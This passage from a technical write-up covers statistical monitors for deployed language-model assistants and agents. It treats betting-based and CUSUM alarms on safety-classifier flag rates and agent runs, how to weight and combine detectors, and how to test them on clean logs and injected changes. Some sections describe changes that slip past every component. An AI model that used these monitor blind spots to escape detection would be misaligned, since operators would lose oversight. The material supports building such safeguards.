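A betting monitor also needs a minimum number of observations. The study limits λ to 1/(2ε), so each frame can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, even if its quality is zero. Reaching 10 from a starting wealth of 1 takes at least six frames, or 0.2 seconds at 30 frames per second. In a six-step agent run, the same bet couldn't raise an alarm before the last step, and a 1% false-alarm limit would require at least twelve steps.

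### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) test a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold, and they find it competitive with E-valuator. They choose the threshold from labelled past runs in one of two ways. The first limits the false-alarm rate on average, and the second, which is stricter, limits it with high confidence. With 99 safe runs and a 5% target, for example, the first allows at most four of those runs to trigger an alarm.

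They compared both versions with two forms of E-valuator on three tasks, and every monitor received the same scores.

| Task | Source of the scores | Which monitors caught more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to MATH problems | a model trained to grade each step | calibrated E-valuator and the stricter threshold were about equal |
| Conversations with people trying to elicit harm | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | calibrated E-valuator |
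| Single responses, token by token | a classifier trained to detect harm in each token | both thresholds |

The thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier on all three tasks, and on MATH those alarms came about halfway through the solution. The version of E-valuator that uses 1/α without calibration caught the most failures on MATH at strict limits, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits with one of the two models.

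The delay comparison averages over only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches just the obvious failures can look fast. In experiments by Sadhuka and colleagues, E-valuator stopped failed MATH runs after 5.5 steps on average at a 30% limit, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. The two studies also used different models and verifiers, so neither result establishes which method is faster.

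Coarse scores may explain part of the disagreement. E-valuator's verifier for tool-using agents was a language model that wrote its probability as text. Such models often repeat a few round numbers, and a threshold can't separate runs that share the same lowest score. This would help explain why the plain threshold used only 12 points of its 40% budget on HotpotQA. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which sorts agent runs into a few risk states, has a similar problem. At a 10% false-alarm budget, 25 of its 48 trained monitors raised no alarm on any test run because too many successful runs had also reached the highest-risk state.

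A fixed threshold doesn't account for scores that change during a normal run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot controllers, uses a threshold that varies at each step with the average and spread of scores in successful runs. This threshold still caps the false-alarm probability for the whole run, as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs.

In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the score mattered more than the rule that used it. When they replaced the MATH grader with the model's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

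### When there is too little evidence to accumulate

Suppose an agent run has twelve steps and the operator allows false alarms in 5% of clean runs. Under the log(T/δ) rule, an alarm needs log(12/0.05), or about 5.5, units of evidence. If the agent goes wrong with nine steps left, each step has to supply about 0.6 units, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. With three steps left, each has to supply about 1.8 units, a ratio of about 6. With one step left, that step has to supply all 5.5 units, a ratio of 240.

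The next table compares a single-step threshold with a rule that adds up the scores of exactly the bad steps. The scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and both rules raise false alarms in at most 5% of runs. Each percentage is the chance that the bad steps trigger an alarm.

| Bad steps | Shift in each, standard deviations | Single-step threshold | Sum of the bad steps |
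|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 37% | 64% |

A real CUSUM would do somewhat worse than the sum, because the start of the bad steps isn't known in advance. Adding up evidence across steps is therefore most useful when a failure leaves many weak signs, and adds nothing when there is a single strong one.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared two monitors on 1,002 agent runs with deliberately introduced faults. One monitor predicted each step from the earlier ones and accumulated its prediction errors with a CUSUM. The other measured how far each step was from normal, without any memory of earlier steps. The CUSUM monitor had the higher detection rate, and the gap grew with the number of steps remaining after the fault. It was 9 percentage points with at most three steps, 14 points with four to eight and 40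 points with nine or more. The monitors also scored steps differently, so accumulation may not account for the whole difference.

Many real failures end too soon after onset for this to work. In AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of onset and 7% had nine or more steps left. With false alarms limited to 5%, the CUSUM monitor detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would. On the few failures with at least nine steps left, it detected 51%, compared with 17% for the monitor without memory.

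Even a long run may contain little evidence of failure until near the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, for research agents on runs of at least 11 steps, measures of the model's uncertainty predicted failure only weakly until 80% to 90% of the run was complete. A better rule for accumulating evidence can't fix that, but a different signal might. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that a model's internal activations predict failure before its behaviour predicts it equally well. Only operators with access to the model's internals can use this signal.

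A monitor can also check directly for a known kind of mistake. Dubey recalculated each agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned, and checked whether the agent had made every required tool call. On 120 new runs, these two checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They don't need to accumulate evidence, but they can't detect a plausible but wrong number returned by a tool.

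## Combining several alternatives in one monitor and testing it

A check for a known mistake covers only that mistake. The operator of a deployed assistant may worry about a silent update that raises the flag rate in every category, a fault in a single category, and a repeat of an earlier search outage. A weighted average of e-detectors can cover all three with one threshold and one false-alarm budget.

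### One statistic for three kinds of change

Let U be the SR statistic for a uniform alternative, L the one for a localized alternative and S the one for a structured alternative. The combined statistic is

M = w₁U + w₂L + w₃S,

where the weights add up to one, and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. The averaging rule from Shin and colleagues applies to any e-detectors for the same baseline, so the ARL is still at least 1/α. The components don't have to resemble each other. U can itself be a mixture over several flag rates, and S can use the scores of a trained classifier.

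In betting terms, the monitor may open new bets worth at most one unit in total at each response. For a response about cooking, it bets w₁ on the uniform alternative, w₂ on a change in the cooking category and w₃ on the structured alternative. As before, the 50 categories don't need separate weights.

As in a mixture over flag rates, a component with weight w needs at most log(1/w) extra units of evidence. If the flag rate rises to 10%, where the KL divergence is 0.084, a weight of 1/3 adds about 13 responses to the delay and a weight of 0.05 adds about 36. Even a weight of 0.001 adds only 82, so a monitor can give an unlikely alternative very little weight and still detect it without a long extra delay. The same weights add more delay when the change is small. At a rate of 3%, a weight of 1/3 adds about 500 responses.

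Weights on start times can add much more to the evidence needed for an alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match outcomes, and gives a bet opened at observation t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)), so a bet opened at observation 10,000 needs 18.4 extra units of log evidence.

### Separate monitors with separate budgets

The operator could instead run three monitors. If each has an ARL of 1.5 million responses, or one false alarm a month, together they may raise three a month. Limiting each monitor to a third of one false alarm a month triples its threshold. This adds log 3 to the log-likelihood evidence required for an alarm, as a weight of 1/3 does in a single combined monitor.

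Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that the combined statistic raises an alarm no later than the first of the separate monitors. The alarm can come earlier if several components rise together, but with three equal weights the gain is at most log 3 units. Usually one component dominates, so the two designs perform almost identically.

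Failing to split the budget is a much bigger mistake. In one of their simulations, 100 separate SR monitors ran for 400 steps, each with a threshold of 8,000. At least one monitor raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change. Multiplying the threshold by 100 reduced this to 3%, but identifying eight of ten changed streams then took 104 observations instead of 61.

A GLR or a CUSUM rescaled to a simulated threshold may meet its ARL target without being an e-detector. Such statistics don't belong in the average, because Ramdas shows that averaging them can break the guarantee. Running them as separate monitors can also be unsafe. For example, a coin-flip rule like the earlier one might raise an alarm at response 1 on heads and at about response 6 million on tails, while a second rule does the opposite with the same coin. Each has an ARL of 3 million, but one of them always raises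 an alarm at response 1. This problem is much smaller for real CUSUMs because their false alarms are spread out, so adding up their false-alarm rates is a reasonable approximation of the combined rate.

A conformal monitor's guarantee covers only stopping rules that use nothing but its p-values, so it may not hold for a combined alarm that also depends on the raw data. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) simulate binary data with a constant 30% rate of ones and stop at the first five zeros in a row. The conformal capital then averages 1.39, above the limit of one for an e-process. They solve this by shrinking the conformal evidence before averaging, with a logarithmic loss of evidence.

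It is simpler to give the conformal monitor its own alarm and a share of the false-alarm budget. The chance of a false alarm from either monitor within t responses is then at most t divided by the overall threshold. This bound alone guarantees only half the target ARL. Doubling both thresholds gives the full guarantee but requires another 0.69 units of log evidence to raise an alarm.

### Weights that learn from the data

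The weights above are fixed. *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (Halme, Poor and Koivunen, 2026) introduces PM-CuSum (Predictive-Mixture CuSum), which adjusts its weights after every observation. Its version for many streams uses two kinds of predictor. The dense predictor assumes that every stream has shifted, by amounts scattered around a common value. The sparse predictor assumes that most streams haven't shifted but a few may have shifted a lot. Each predictor makes a separate forecast from the last 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 observations, giving 14 forecasts in all.

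When the next observation arrives, PM-CuSum takes three steps:

1. It averages the probability densities that the 14 forecasts gave to the observation, using the current weights.
2. It divides this average by the baseline density and adds the log of the ratio to a CUSUM.
3. It multiplies each forecast's weight by the density that forecast gave, rescales the weights to add up to one, and redistributes a small share equally so that no weight vanishes.

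The weights therefore favour short windows just after a change and move towards longer ones as new data accumulate. Changing the weights also keeps the alternatives from being averaged into a single one, as they would be with fixed weights.

A threshold of log(ARL) is valid for PM-CuSum, as it is for other plug-in monitors. The exponential of the CUSUM is also an e-detector, so PM-CuSum can be one component of a larger average.

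Halme and colleagues prove that the delay exceeds log(ARL)/KL by a term of order (log log ARL)², compared with √(log ARL) for the best single window. We can infer little about practical monitors from this because, ignoring constants, (log log ARL)² is smaller than √(log ARL) only when log(ARL) exceeds about 5,500. For an ARL of 1.5 million, log(ARL) is only 14.2.

The simulations are more useful. They used 100 streams of normally distributed data, an ARL of 5,000 and changes in 1 to 100 streams. The total KL divergence was always 0.5. When only a few streams changed, PM-CuSum was nearly as fast as Chan's rule and Xie and Siegmund's rule. When 50 or 100 streams changed, it was faster than the rules designed for sparse changes. When the shifts tended to go in the same direction, it was clearly faster than every rule except the GLR at 100 streams, but it was weaker when an intermediate number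 of streams changed.

A version that plugged in the average of each window did much worse. Halme and colleagues attribute this to ignoring the uncertainty in that average, but that explains only part of the gap. Estimating 100 averages from w observations loses 100/(2w) units of evidence per step, so with 0.5 units available, only the 128-observation window can gain evidence overall. Allowing for the uncertainty reduces that window's loss by less than 1%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the assumptions about the pattern of shifts built into the dense and sparse predictors.

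PM-CuSum needs a fully known baseline, and its theory assumes independent observations. It looks best suited to average risk scores by category. For rare flags, a fixed mixture is easier to run and explain.

### Choosing components and weights

The designer should first list the feared changes and estimate each one's likely size, reach (the share of traffic it affects) and rough probability. Past incidents are the best source for this list.

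The next step is to replay each incident, or a simulated version, through the component meant to detect it and average the log scores. This average estimates how fast evidence accumulates in that component. The expected rate equals the KL divergence if the component uses the right distribution for the incident. About 900 responses from an incident with a 10% flag rate are enough to estimate it to within 20% (one standard error). If the average is negative, the component needs a different assumed flag rate.

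Likelihood and harm then determine the weights. Suppose change i has probability πᵢ, does harm hᵢ per response until the alarm, and supplies KLᵢ units of evidence per response. The expected harm caused by splitting the budget is the sum of

πᵢ × hᵢ × log(1/wᵢ) / KLᵢ,

which is smallest when each weight is proportional to πᵢhᵢ/KLᵢ. Harder changes to detect therefore get more weight, provided they are also likely and harmful.

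If harm means extra flagged responses, reach doesn't affect the result of this formula. A rise to 10% across all traffic adds 0.08 flagged responses and provides 0.084 units of evidence per response. If the same rise occurs in only one category out of 50, both numbers are 50 times smaller, so the ratio of harm to evidence is still 0.95. The ratio does depend on the size of the rise. It is 4.5 for a rise to 3% and 0.6 for a rise to 20%.

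During testing, the designer should record how much each component contributes to M when the alarm sounds. The designer can remove a component that never contributes the most, but mainly to make the monitor simpler. Removing a component with a weight of 0.05 saves the others only 0.05 units of evidence, or less than one response at a flag rate of 10%. New weights, like a new assumed rate, should apply only to later bets.

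### Replaying clean logs

Estimating a long ARL takes a lot of data. False-alarm times are roughly exponential, so their standard deviation is about equal to their mean. With n complete runs, the relative standard error is about 1/√n, so reaching 10% takes 100 runs and reaching 5% takes 400. Dandapanthula and Ramdas used 1,500 fresh runs to check most of their thresholds for an ARL of 1,000, which gives a relative standard error of about 2.5%.

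For an ARL of 1.5 million responses, 100 runs require about 150 million responses. A computer can simulate that many, but a service with 50,000 responses a day would take more than eight years to log them. The operator can stop simulated runs early and estimate the ARL by dividing the total number of responses by the number of alarms. The precision then depends on the number of alarms, so 100 alarms still give a precision of about 10%.

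Real logs can support a weaker check, based on Ramdas's bound on early false alarms. If the monitor replays each clean day separately, starting from zero, it should raise an alarm on at most one day in 30 on average. If the days are independent, 90 clean days without an alarm give 95% confidence that the monitor meets this limit. With 300 clean days, ten alarms would be acceptable, but 20 would be strong evidence that the baseline is wrong.

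This check can also reveal a cluster of false alarms soon after each restart. The test days must differ from those used to set the baseline.

### Injecting changes

To test detection, the operator adds artificial changes to clean logs. Marking a random 1.02% of unflagged responses as flagged raises the flag rate from 2% to 3%. Splicing in responses from real incidents or sending logged prompts to a deliberately altered model is more realistic because it also reproduces clustering and shifts in the scores.

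Injection tests need fewer runs than false-alarm tests. For rises to 3% or 10%, the standard deviation of the detection delay is about half its mean, so 100 injections give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. Some injected changes should start at random times so that the test measures typical as well as worst-case performance. The test should also count missed changes separately.

The operator can plot the results as a grid, with flag rates of 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% on one axis and the number of affected categories (one, five, 25 or all 50) on the other. The injected changes should include some kinds that the design left out, such as a slow ramp, a burst of 50 responses or a change that affects only new users.

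This kind of test can reveal changes that every component misses. Suppose a monitor has one component for a rise to 3% in all traffic and another for a rise to 10% in any one category. If ten of the 50 categories rise to 4%, the overall rate becomes 2.4%, just below the first component's break-even rate of 2.47%, and the rate in each affected category is below the second component's break-even rate of 5%. Neither component gains evidence on average, even though the service produces 200 extra flagged responses a day. The designer can add a component for a rise to 4% within a category, or decide that 200 extra a day is tolerable.

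### A complete design

An assistant with web search serves 50,000 users a day. The monitor scores one response per user per day, so one person's repeated attempts can't cluster. Prompts fall into 50 equally common categories, five of which rely on search. A million clean responses show a flag rate of 2% in every category and at every hour. The threshold is 1.5 million, which guarantees an average of at most one false alarm a month.

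The operator gives a 30% probability to a fault in one category, 20% to a search fault, 10% to each of four sizes of general rise, and 10% to a broken classifier that stops flagging anything. The weight formula gives the rounded weights below. The uniform component, which covers general rises and falls, gets a total weight of 0.65.

| Change | Component | Weight | Delay in responses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
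| All traffic rises to 3% | uniform | 0.30 | 3,900 | 1.9 hours |
| All traffic rises to 5% | uniform | 0.15 | 700 | 20 minutes |
| All traffic rises to 10% | uniform | 0.05 | 170 | 5 minutes |
| All traffic rises to 20% | uniform | 0.05 | 52 | 90 seconds |
| Classifier stops flagging | uniform, tuned to a fall to 0.5% | 0.10 | 810 | 23 minutes |
| One category rises to 10% | localized | 0.20 | 7,600 | 3.6 hours |
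| All five search categories rise to 10% | structured | 0.15 | 1,550 | 45 minutes |

The delays for rises use a continuous approximation for an SR statistic that starts at zero,

[log(threshold × KL / w) − 0.58] / KL,

counted in responses from the affected stream and then converted to overall traffic. It is more accurate for small changes than the basic delay law, which would give about 7,000 responses for the first row. Each row counts only its own component, so evidence from the others could make the alarm slightly earlier. A monitor devoted entirely to a rise to 3% would take about 3,400 responses, so covering the other six changes adds about 540.

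The whole monitor stores 56 numbers and updates at most seven of them per response.

Announced model updates get a separate test because the operator knows when the change would start. In their work on policy effects, van Meer and Koning similarly expect a test for any departure from exchangeability to have less power against a one-time shift than a test designed for that shift. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per update, a single bet that starts at the update needs only 4.6 units of evidence, or about 55 responses if the flag rate jumps to 10%. With monthly updates, this test would add about one false alarm every eight years.

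### After an alarm

Many alarms will be false even if the monitor works as designed. If real changes happen once every three months and false alarms once a month, only about one alarm in four is real. The first step should therefore be to investigate, unless the flagged responses themselves show serious harm.

The operator first checks which component contributed most to M. If it was the one for a falling rate, the classifier may have broken, and a few prompts known to trigger it will show whether it has. If it was the search component, the engineers can test the search tool directly. If it was the component for a general rise, the operator compares the flag rate with the rate at the same hour on earlier days and sends a fixed set of prompts to the model to see whether its answers have changed. Meanwhile, reviewers label a larger random sample of responses to check whether harm has risen.

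The first alarm may identify only a small share of the streams that changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas's rule declares r of K streams changed if each of the r has a statistic of at least K/(αr). In their simulations, 50 of 100 streams changed. The first report came about 29 observations after the change and correctly named only two streams on average, while identifying 40 of the 50 took about 77 observations. The operator should therefore keep the category statistics running during the investigation and not assume that unnamed categories are safe.

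If the cause is a fault, the operator fixes it and restarts the monitor, preferably with a head start. If the cause is a harmless but lasting change, such as a new group of users, the operator collects fresh reference data and sets a new baseline. The operator also logs each false alarm with its cause. At the permitted rate, about 8% of months will have three or more false alarms by chance, but if such months keep recurring, the baseline needs revising.
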